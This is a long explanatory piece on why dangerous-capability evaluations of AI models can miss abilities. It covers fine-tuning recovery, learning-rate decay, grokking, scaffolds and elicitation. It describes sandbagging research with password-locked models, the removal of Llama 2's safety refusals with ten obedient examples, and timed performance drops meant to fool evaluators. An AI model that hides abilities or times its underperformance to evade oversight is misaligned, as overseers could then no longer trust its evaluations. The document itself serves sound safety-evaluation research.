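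Before retraining, the researchers counted an answer as correct if its first token was right, but afterwards they required the whole answer to match. The second measure is stricter, so the change in measure cannot explain the recovery. A more serious limitation is that they retrained the model on half of a very large set of questions. That is far more data than an evaluator would usually have for a dangerous skill, and the result does not show how little would have been enough.

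Another of their experiments needed much less data, though it concerned what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The researchers took Llama 2, a chat model from Meta that had undergone extensive safety training, and trained it on ten examples that encourage complete obedience. Its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then brought the score back to about 99%.

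Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied when old facts return without retraining on them. They trained a small language model on two sets of invented people, A and B. Questions about the two sets had no answers in common, so if someone in A came from Boston, nobody in B did. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers were drawn only from B's. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the new answers were drawn from both sets, recall of A declined slowly without the collapse and recovery.

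They explain the collapse with a simplified mathematical model. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question:

k = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e

Here μ is a part that all the keys share, e is a part specific to one fact, and α sets the size of the shared part. Questions about different people's home towns, for example, use the same words apart from the name. An update on one fact also moves the model's internal state for every question with a similar key. At the start of fine-tuning, the model makes similar errors on all the new facts, because it has not yet learned to favour their range of answers. The updates therefore add up, and the internal states for all the old facts move together:

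rate of movement = −α × (average error signal from the new facts)

This common shift favours the new range of answers whatever the question. The facts about A lose out, but the differences between them survive.

Recovery depends on normalisation, a stage in the network that rescales each internal state to a fixed size. After rescaling, a large common shift shrinks the part of the state that identifies a particular fact. Early in fine-tuning, this reduces errors because the identifying parts for the new facts still lead to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with them too, so further training reduces the shift and the old facts become accessible again. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

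When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the outputs of their small language model, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. When they varied the learning rate and batch size, the number of steps before the lowest point changed by a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts at that point stayed nearly the same. That accuracy was therefore a better guide to timing than the step count, although the low point came later in the learning when the model had fewer new facts to learn.

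Palit and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on OLMo 2, a real language model with 1 billion weights, and tracked facts it already knew. In one run, the new facts gave invented people randomly chosen employers, cities and languages. Recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. In another run, the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, and recall of the old facts did not recover, even after the model had learned every new fact. They suggest that the common shift remained useful in this run because the type of product gives a clue to the type of manufacturer. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts differ in other ways and that they studied only one pretrained model.

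A direct change to the weights revealed the old facts in the second run, where more training would not have. The researchers took the change that fine-tuning had made to each block of weights and removed its largest component. This restored most of the old facts in both runs, while removing a random component of the same size made no difference. Removing the largest component also reduced recall of the new facts, but a developer with checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning could still use this method to look for lost abilities without retraining the model.

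Success after very little fine-tuning suggests that the model already had most of the ability. An evaluator can check how much a model learns from the examples alone by giving the same fine-tuning to a comparable model that never had the ability. If the original model's score stays low, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the fine-tuning may have been too short or used the wrong examples.

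### Checkpoints taken before the learning rate falls

A checkpoint taken during pre-training can also look weaker than the finished model. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In a common schedule, the developer raises the rate at the start, holds it constant for most of the run and then reduces it almost to zero. During the constant phase, the weights keep moving by relatively large amounts, and benchmark scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. The final reduction, called learning-rate decay, lets the weights settle.

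NVIDIA kept the learning rate constant for the first 20 trillion tokens of Nemotron 3 Super's training, then lowered it to a hundredth over the last 5 trillion. To estimate the model's quality along the way, the developers averaged the weights of recent checkpoints, which imitates the effect of lowering the learning rate and takes little computation. They tried averaging over 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens of training. While the learning rate was constant, the best of the three merged models scored 2 to 4 points higher than the ordinary checkpoint on the average of 12 benchmarks. The difference narrowed once the learning rate began to fall and had almost disappeared by the end of training.

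An ordinary checkpoint from the constant phase therefore scored a few points below what the same training could already produce. Choosing the best of three averages by their scores on these same benchmarks slightly exaggerates the difference. But an average over 12 benchmarks can hide a larger change on one of them, so an evaluator testing for a single dangerous skill cannot assume that its score would change by the same amount.

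*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares averaging checkpoints with decaying the learning rate. The researchers trained two copies of a model for another 250 billion tokens, one at a constant learning rate and one with decay. Early on, averages of the constant-rate checkpoints beat both copies, and later they performed about as well as the copy with decay. In NVIDIA's tests on a smaller model, averaging did better than decay when the decay lasted about 500 billion tokens, but not when it lasted 1 trillion or more.

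The training data can also change near the end of a run. NVIDIA switched to higher-quality data after 20 trillion tokens, just as the learning rate began to fall. Averaging earlier checkpoints cannot show what the model will learn from data it has not yet seen. *WSM* (2025) also reports a test in which researchers started from one checkpoint and lowered the learning rate along different curves over the same 100 billion tokens, and the choice of curve affected the benchmark results.

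*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) measured how much learning-rate decay reduced prediction error in small language models and found consistently larger reductions in the larger ones. If evaluators add a fixed number of points to every mid-training score, a correction based on a small model could therefore be too low for a large one.

Learning rate decay improves a pretrained model's scores, but *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models can do better after fine-tuning if the developer skips it. The experiments used models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. A checkpoint that scores lower at the end of pre-training may therefore become the stronger product, so a developer who wants to predict the product's abilities should fine-tune the checkpoint before testing it.

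### Systems that keep learning in use

Some systems change after release even though their developer has stopped training them. An assistant may save notes about earlier tasks and read them when it starts a new one. Its weights w stay the same, but the notes become part of the conditions B under which it works, so its chance of success p(w, B) can change.

A single test on the day of release cannot show whether an assistant that keeps notes improves with use. The evaluator could first test the assistant with no notes, then let it complete a stated number of realistic tasks, such as 100, and test it again. A third test, with the notes removed, would show whether they account for any improvement. The later tests need new questions of equal difficulty, since the notes might contain answers to the old ones. Running each test on a copy of the system is safer, because the test then doesn't add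 to the original's notes. The notes may also lower the score, for example if the assistant saved a wrong conclusion and keeps relying on it.

Other systems may update their weights in use, for example by training each night on the day's data, and they face the problems described above repeatedly. In one of Lee and Storkey's experiments, image classifiers reached about 73% accuracy on new images when they trained on all the data together. When the same data arrived in portions of 1,000 images, with almost no access to earlier portions, accuracy was about 45%. After training on each portion, the classifier got every image in it right, but its accuracy on those images soon fell to about the same level as on images it had never seen. A test straight after an update can therefore overstate how much the system will remember.

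De Lange and colleagues warn that someone who controls the incoming data could deliberately cause a sudden drop in performance. In a capability evaluation, that person could time the drop to produce a low score. An evaluator can reduce the risk by testing on unannounced dates and keeping a copy of the system from before each update.

The closest counterpart to sleep would be a system processing its experience between sessions, such as by replaying stored examples to retrain its weights or condensing a week of notes into a summary. An overnight delay could then change the result of an evaluation, but only because of this processing. If the evaluator copies the system and the scheduled processing never runs on the copy, waiting overnight will not change the copy.

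### How long to wait in each case

| What has changed | When to test | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the weights and notes are fixed | Immediately | More attempts, or different prompts and tools |
| One batch of new training data, with momentum of 0.9 | At every step for about 50 further steps, then again later in training | The score just before the batch |
| The kind of training data | Often at first, then after the model has learned the new material and the older scores have levelled off | The last checkpoint before the change, and a briefly retrained copy |
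| The amount of pre-training, with the learning rate still constant | After decay, or on a copy with its own short decay | An average of recent checkpoints |
| The notes an assistant keeps | After a stated number of tasks | The same system without its notes |
| Weights or notes that the system processes between sessions | After the processing has finished, and again after several more rounds | A copy from before the processing |

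A number of steps that suits one training run may not suit another. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two Japanese language models trained on the same 6.3 trillion tokens in the first phase. One model took 3 million steps and the other 1.5 million, because the second had batches twice as large. If both were retested after 10,000 steps, the second would therefore have trained on twice as much text between tests. An evaluator should record both the steps and the tokens, along with the model's progress on the new material. Even after scores have levelled off, some abilities appear only with much more training, as the next section discusses.

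Before a developer releases a checkpoint, the evaluator should test it as it is and also look back at earlier ones. If an earlier checkpoint could plan a network attack and the final one cannot, the final model may have lost the skill for good, or training may have ended during a temporary drop. In the second case, anyone who obtained the weights could bring the skill back with a little fine-tuning, even if prompts alone never revealed it.

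## Abilities that appear only with much more training

Some abilities stay at or near zero for most of a training run and then appear within comparatively few steps. A checkpoint saved before such a jump lacks the ability, unlike one saved during a temporary drop in performance. A failed test is therefore correct about that checkpoint, but it doesn't predict whether the ability will appear later in the run.

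If a checkpoint has not been trained enough to have an ability, better prompts and more attempts will not help. The evaluator has to test a later checkpoint or find evidence of whether further training would produce the ability.

### Memorising first and generalising later

In the best-known case, Power and colleagues trained networks in 2022 on modular arithmetic, where counting past the last number starts again from zero, as on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 5 × 2 is 3, because 10 is 3 more than 7, and 3 / 5 is 2, because division reverses multiplication. Some networks solved the training problems early, kept failing new ones, and learned to solve the new ones only after much more training. Power and colleagues called this grokking, and others call it delayed generalisation. Blanc and colleagues had noticed the same behaviour in simpler systems in 2020, according to *To Grok Grokking*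 (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026).

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the delay in epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data:

delay = (first epoch with 98% validation accuracy) − (first epoch with 99% training accuracy)

Validation accuracy is the score on problems withheld from training. If a network reaches 99% on the training problems at epoch 50 and 98% on the withheld ones at epoch 900, the delay is 850 epochs. A negative delay counts as zero. Song and Ye set the validation threshold slightly lower than the training threshold because some runs stayed just above 98% for many epochs, and they did not want to count those as delayed.

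The task was division modulo a prime number. With the prime 113, there are 12,656 possible problems, and half were used for training. The models were small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in a range of sizes, with ten random starting points for each size. The smallest could not learn the task. Somewhat larger ones learned to solve new problems with no delay, and even larger ones memorised the training problems before learning to solve new ones.

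Some of the networks that showed no delay had ample room to memorise every answer. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. To time memorisation by itself, they gave the networks equally large sets of problems with random answers, so that there was no rule to find. The results roughly followed a curve:

time to memorise ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 × f) epochs

where f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the dataset would fill. A dataset that fills half the capacity takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise, and one that fills a tenth takes about 37. As networks grow, the time they need to find the general rule falls less steeply, so at some size memorising becomes the faster process. Consistent delays began at sizes that tracked this crossing point, although with a systematic offset.

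A developer who does a trial run with a small model could therefore see performance on new problems and training problems improve together, and then find that the full-sized model improves on new problems only after a long delay. Enlarging the dataset has the opposite effect to enlarging the model. Song and Ye's curves predicted that above a prime of about 168, no network of any size would show a delay from every starting point. They then tested primes of 197 and 199, and no network did.

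### How training settings change the delay

Xu and colleagues prove that changing the training settings can make the delay arbitrarily long or remove it. They study ridge regression with more features than training examples. The model's output is a weighted sum of the features, and training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Their update rule shows where the delay comes from. The training examples determine some combinations of weights and leave the others at their random starting values. These leftovers make no difference on the training examples but spoil the answers on new ones, and only weight decay removes them:

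leftover after t steps = (1 − η × λ)^t × leftover at the start

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the leftover halves about every 6,900 steps. With λ = 0.0001, halving takes ten times as long, but the time to fit the training examples hardly changes. In experiments with small neural networks, Xu and colleagues found that the delay depended on the settings in a similar way. They conclude that developers can avoid delayed generalisation by tuning such settings, without changing the type of model or the learning algorithm.

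More weight decay is not always better, however. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model that has one weak but perfectly informative feature and hundreds of irrelevant ones. In a small training set, the irrelevant features happen to correlate with the answers, so the model fits those first and learns the informative feature slowly. This produces a delay even with no weight decay at all. The model's final reliance on the informative feature is

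max(0, 1 − λ / (ε × q))

where ε is the strength of that feature and q is roughly the share of the answers that the irrelevant features cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 irrelevant features, q is about 0.1. If ε is 0.01 and λ is 0.001, the result is zero, and in the corresponding experiment the model never reached 95% accuracy on new examples. A tenth of that weight decay gives 0.9, and the theory puts the requirement for 95% accuracy at about 0.83.

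Two training runs can both have excellent scores on the training examples and poor scores on new examples for thousands of steps, although only one will ever improve on the new examples. An evaluator who has the scores but not the training settings cannot tell which run will improve.

### Whether large models show this delay

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that delayed generalisation hardly matters in practice. Researchers have mostly found it in small sets of algorithmic problems, and it usually becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. Some have produced it with other kinds of data, but they did so by starting the network with unusually large weights. When the paper was written, attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed. In large-scale training, scores on new examples normally follow scores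 on training examples closely.

There is little evidence that grokking occurs in large language models. Xu and colleagues mention in passing that others have encountered it there, but their proof and experiments concern small systems. There is also reason to expect little grokking in pre-training, because the delay in grokking arises when a model sees the same examples often enough to memorise them, and developers typically show a language model most of its text only once or a few times. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for many epochs is closer to the conditions of the original experiments.

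An evaluator therefore has little reason to expect a large pre-training run to memorise first and generalise much later. But a score can also stay flat for a long time because the model is failing its training problems too. Researchers have seen this in language models of ordinary design.

### A puzzle that a model failed in 128 attempts

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can give a language model an ability it lacked. They needed problems that could not have appeared in any model's training data, so they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles. The full problem set, which also includes other kinds of programming, is called DELTA.

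In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues used 742 puzzles to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and 100 to test it. Each puzzle required a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. Before training, the model solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

At every training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all of a puzzle's test cases and 0 otherwise. The training method compares the 16 attempts and makes the better ones more likely. When all 16 earn zero, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that puzzle. As expected, training stagnated.

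Sun and colleagues then tried partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every case. When the researchers went back to the all-or-nothing reward, starting from a checkpoint trained with partial credit, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model also solved the test puzzles.

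The number of attempts helps explain the long wait. At a success rate of 0.01%, the 768 attempts in one step produce a success about once every 13 steps, so the model seldom gets anything to learn from. As successes become more common, the model learns more and its success rate rises faster. The change would also have seemed abrupt to someone watching. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 processors, so the 450 steps took about a day and a third.

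An evaluator who found that Qwen3-4B could not solve these puzzles, and retested it after any amount of the ordinary training, would have gotten the same result. The model learned to solve them because the researchers changed the reward. A forecast that it would stay unable to solve them would therefore have been right only if the reward had stayed the same.

In another experiment, continued training was enough for the ability to appear. The model had to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a moving or rotating container. It could already solve a few of the easiest problems, so the researchers used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. The success rate stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to around 70%, because the model could learn from its rare early successes.

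Partial credit did not always help. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, which require the factory to add colours to the front of the tape, the share of test cases passed rose modestly and levelled off, while the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero. The choice of practice material also mattered. The researchers trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and then on the target puzzles. The model reached near-complete mastery of the target puzzles when the intermediate family involved matching patterns, but its success rate stayed low when that family involved comparing binary numbers.

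Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but it differs from the delay in modular arithmetic. Their model was failing the training puzzles during the wait, whereas Song and Ye's networks had already memorised theirs. The objection that delayed generalisation is rare outside small tasks therefore does not refute this result. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second model with 14 billion weights. However, Manufactoria is an artificial setting, chosen because it was unfamiliar to the models.

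It is also unclear how much of the ability was new. In a failed attempt shown in the paper, the untrained model correctly planned a machine to track how much of the sequence it had matched, but the machine rejected a tape at the first wrong colour instead of continuing to look. After training, the model's machine went back to the appropriate stage and continued. Sceptics cited by Sun and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Zero successes in 128 attempts is evidence against this view, but it does not rule out a success rate of one in many thousands.

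A test can also come too late. When the researchers kept training the model on the pattern-matching puzzles after it had mastered them, its performance eventually collapsed. An evaluator who tested only checkpoints from before the jump and after the collapse would have missed the ability.

### Why a score stays flat

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) present a theory of such plateaus in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They analyse a simplified transformer that must apply a chain of operations in order and earns a reward only if the final result is right. It already knows each operation but must learn to pick the right one at each step. With d possible results, a guess has a 1 in d chance of being right.

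For long chains, the model at the start of training does no better than guessing, and its rare successes are mostly lucky, so they teach it almost nothing. Developers usually train on a mixture of easy and hard problems, however. Huang and colleagues represent this with chains of several lengths, each R times as long as the one before. They count a length as visible when the model solves 1% of its problems and as mastered at 99%. If R is large, the wait between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

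wait ≈ (L / η) × d^(C − 1)

where L is the longest chain in the mixture, η is the learning rate and C is a constant that depends on the model's existing skills. With a moderate R, the wait is shorter by a factor of at least d^(C² / (C + R)). In either case the climb from 1% to 99% is fast, because its length depends on the length of the chain and not on a high power of d.

The model keeps improving before the ability appears, although its scores do not show it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve 95% of five-step problems but only 37% of hundred-step ones. If it improves to 99.9% per step, its score on five-step problems rises only to 99.5%, while its score on hundred-step problems rises to 90%. Training on short problems keeps improving the model's choice of operations long after it seems to have mastered them, and eventually it can solve the long ones.

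The researchers also trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths. Progress was steady when the training data included every intermediate length, but when the data skipped lengths, the models made no progress on the longer ones for long periods and then improved suddenly or not at all. To judge whether a model will soon be able to solve a hard task, an evaluator should therefore check how well it does on slightly easier versions and whether the training data contains them.

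Plateaus occur in ordinary language-model training too. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model with 44 million weights on biographies of invented people. The model quickly learned which birthplaces, employers and so on were common. Its predictions then stopped improving for a while, at the level an ideal model would reach without knowing anything about any particular person. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people, and it was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others.

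During the plateau, the model was learning which earlier words to use. To recall a person's birthplace, it has to direct its attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier words, to the person's name. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by training a new model from scratch with the attention patterns of an earlier model at various stages of training. Patterns from later in the plateau generally made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed the plateau. Training had been building useful attention patterns throughout the plateau, but the model could not use them to recall facts until they were nearly complete.

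### Whether the scoring creates the jump

Some researchers suspect that many sudden jumps in performance come from how evaluators score the model. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that Kumar and colleagues made this point about grokking, where a plot of accuracy looks much more dramatic than a plot of prediction error. Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar argument about "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly in large language models.

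The argument rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a task has ten steps and the grader passes the model only if all ten are right:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

When a test requires every step to be correct, a model whose accuracy per step rises steadily from 50% to 70% will hardly improve its score. A further rise to 90% takes the score from almost zero to more than a third. The score jumps even though the skill grows smoothly, and grading each step would have shown that growth before the jump.

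Coarse scoring explains some jumps but not all of them. In two experiments, a finer score would have given little warning. Zucchet and colleagues tracked the model's average prediction error, which reflects small changes in probability, and it was also flat during the plateau. In the Manufactoria experiment, partial credit stopped rising after about 100 steps, long before the model could solve the puzzles.

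For a safety decision, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters, because an intruder who completes nine of the ten steps needed to reach a database has not reached it. If a model goes from 3% to 35% on the whole attack within a few weeks of training, the danger has risen sharply even though the underlying skill grew gradually. The argument about scoring is a good reason for evaluators to record partial results, but the sudden rise in complete successes is still real.

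### Signs that a jump may be near

Partial credit is the easiest warning sign to check, since the evaluator often already has the data. A model that regularly completes seven steps of a simulated attack should be tested more often than one that fails at the first. But partial credit rose in both of the Manufactoria families described above, and the model went on to master only one of them. A rise is therefore evidence of progress, but only weak evidence that the model will eventually master the task.

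The evaluator can also measure the probability that the model gives to a correct answer. If this rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, a test with 100 attempts will almost certainly record no successes either time, but the logarithm of the probability will show the hundredfold improvement. The method works best when there is only one correct answer. A programming task may have thousands of correct solutions, and the probability of the one the evaluator wrote down can stay low while the model gets better at producing others. The method also doesn't always give a warning, because the prediction error that stayed flat in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment is an average of such logarithms.

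When every outward score is flat, evaluators can still look for progress inside the model. A progress measure is a quantity that rises steadily while the test score stays flat. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, the share of attention going to the person's name rose throughout the plateau. Nanda and colleagues (2023), whose work Xu and colleagues and Jeffares and van der Schaar both discuss, traced grokking to the gradual strengthening of a structured mechanism inside the network. In these cases, however, the researchers knew which mechanism to look for. Nobody has a comparable description of what happens inside a large model as it becomes able to plan a network attack, so for now a progress measure is most useful for explaining a jump that has already happened.

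A more practical approach is to give a copy of the checkpoint some extra training and see how it responds. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, training each copy for 500 steps of reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems. Two of the checkpoints scored 3.5% beforehand, so an ordinary test would have rated them equal. With rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

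Training that rewarded correct answers helped much more after longer pre-training. At the checkpoint taken after 34 billion tokens, it raised the score by only 0.4 percentage points on average. The checkpoint taken after 3,896 billion tokens scored 2.5% before this extra training, and between 61.5% and 90.5% after it in all four runs. It would have been wrong to conclude from the 2.5% score that the ability was far off.

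One weakness of such a probe is that the rewards may teach the model the task. Mao and colleagues therefore repeated the training with random rewards, assigned as if by a coin toss after each answer. They prove that these rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. The model can still improve, because the problems prompt it to do some useful things and the random rewards sometimes reinforce them. At the end of pre-training, random rewards added 4.3 points on average. The developers then switched to a smaller set of carefully chosen data, and after 5 billion tokens of it the checkpoint scored 13.5%. Starting from that checkpoint, four of eight runs with random rewards rose to between 59.0% and 77.5%.

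When Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematical problem, one checkpoint still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never went above 23%. So the model was getting better at using something it had already learned, although they acknowledge that it may only have become better at choosing its words.

Random rewards are too erratic to be a reliable warning. The other four runs from the same checkpoint made no such gains, so an evaluator who did only one run would have had an even chance of missing the effect. Across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Rewards for correct answers gave a much clearer signal at the end of pre-training. They also test more directly whether modest further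 training would produce the ability, since someone who wants the ability will use correct answers for the rewards if they have them.

A probe's result applies only to the skill the probe trains. Training with rewards for correct answers brought OLMo 2's checkpoint at 462 billion tokens to 97.5% on questions that required it to look up and combine invented facts, but to only 8.5% on arithmetic. To learn whether a checkpoint is close to planning network attacks, an evaluator would have to train a copy on network attacks. If the probe succeeds, that copy is more dangerous than the model under test, and the evaluator has to guard or delete it.

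## Abilities that evaluators have not yet drawn out

A model's score can rise while its weights w stay the same, because the evaluator has found conditions B, such as a better prompt, better tools or a better scaffold, that raise p(w, B). If the same weights fail one test and pass a fair repeat with better tools, the first result was a false negative for the model with those tools. Evaluators also use small amounts of fine-tuning on a copy of the model to draw out abilities, although this changes the copy's weights.

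### A security test repeated with better tools

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, which includes tests of whether language models can find and exploit memory errors in short programs. The models scored poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt this kind of attack and defence. That June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated the tests on two of the same models and two newer ones.

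Glazunov and Brand considered the original set-up unrealistically hard. The model received the full source code of a program and had to reply with a single input that would break it. The model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime, which let models browse the code, run Python and watch the program in a debugger. Naptime checked each proposed solution automatically, and a run could last up to 16 steps.

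They also repeated the original prompt up to 20 times, so that the effect of extra attempts could be seen separately. These are the scores, out of 1, on tests in which the model had to exploit a buffer overflow, an error that lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
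|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Meta had reported a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. The model did far better in one attempt with tools than in 20 without them, and more attempts at the original prompt would probably not have closed the gap. With that prompt, it produced only partial solutions worth half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at around 0.5.

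The two weaker models gained little at first. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of skill to benefit from a complex scaffold. But they also noticed that the prompt, which they had copied from Meta, left out the fact that the task was to exploit a memory error. When they added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

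In a second group of tests, the model had to crash more complicated programs. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but this headline improvement is misleading because Glazunov and Brand had also added software that detects memory errors more reliably. That change alone raised the score for one attempt at the original prompt to 0.32. They then found that some of the programs had an unintended weak point that made them easy to crash. With that removed and 20 attempts allowed in each case, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with the original prompt and 0.55 in Naptime. With a single attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime than without it. An evaluator who changes several things at once should therefore also test each change separately, or they may attribute to the new tools an improvement that came from an easier test.

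The repeat evaluation overturned Meta's scores more clearly than it overturned Meta's conclusion. Glazunov and Brand agreed that models needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. Those researchers have to find the right place to look in a large system, without knowing in advance whether there is a bug.

### How much a scaffold can change a score

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five recent models. GAIA is a set of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. One scaffold, ReAct, let the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, with the same model in all three roles. The third had the model write a full plan before carrying it out. Each model had three attempts at each of 139 questions, which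 covered two levels of difficulty.

On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. The strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from the structured scaffolds on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The ReAct scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, so some of the gap may come from the tool. Starace also left the models' extended reasoning switched off, and the gaps might differ with it on.

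Scores on programming tests also vary with the scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored higher in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, than in a scaffold with only a command line. But a specialised product does not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measured how long a task, in human working time, each model could complete, and found that neither product beat METR's default scaffolds when used with the model it was built for.

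A scaffold can also make a model check its own work. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad this way. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the model writes a proof, looks for mistakes and corrects them, for up to 30 rounds. The software accepts a proof after it passes five checks and stops after ten consecutive failures. It can run this process 100 times in parallel.

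Checking helps because a model can often find errors that it failed to avoid. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro could reach correct final answers to Olympiad problems when asked directly, but its proofs for the same problems lost marks for errors and gaps. Its marks improved noticeably when it checked and revised its proofs.

In the first version of the Olympiad experiment, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a general hint on two of the problems, such as to try mathematical induction. This left open whether the hint had supplied the hardest step. The researchers later got solutions to both problems without hints, using more computation. If a model succeeds only after a hint, repeating the test without the hint and with more computation can help show how much the hint contributed.

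If a model still fails after evaluators have worked on prompts and scaffolds, someone else may know a better method. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only a test configuration if it leaves out the elicitation method. The method can also change partway through a series of results. Epoch AI notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a higher score after that date could come from the scaffold rather than a better model.

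### Fine-tuning on examples of the task

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability even when no one has found the right prompt for it. The evaluator trains a copy of the model on correct examples and tests it on new ones. To find out how well this works, researchers need models that they know have an ability ordinary prompts do not reveal.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. In the programming experiment, they trained DeepSeek 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to write good programs with the password and to imitate the poor programs of a much smaller model without it. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. The score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

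On tasks that require long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter gives the model much less information than a full solution. Training on one easily recognised kind of problem could also unlock performance on other kinds, and even abilities locked with a different password.

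The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers written by a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model performed better than Llama 7B but worse than it did with the password, no matter how many examples they added. The same could happen with a dangerous skill if the model is better at it than the experts who write the examples. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises the related possibility that a model may do best with strategies no human would use, so that imitating human solutions makes it perform worse.

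If nobody can write good examples but the evaluator can recognise good answers, the evaluator can use reinforcement learning instead. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it usually recovered most of the hidden performance if they first trained the model on examples that were low-quality but not too poor. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding successes, so there is nothing to reward if the model never succeeds, as with the factory puzzles in the previous section.

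Researchers had hidden these abilities by fine-tuning, so further fine-tuning might easily recover them. To address this, Greenblatt and colleagues also locked models during their original training and got broadly similar results. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a lock intended to be harder to break, which changes the model's internal representations as well as its answers. Prefilling, which means writing the first words of the answer for the model, partly recovered the hidden ability without any training. An evaluator can therefore try prefilling first, but a failure after prefilling is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than a failure after fine-tuning on good examples.

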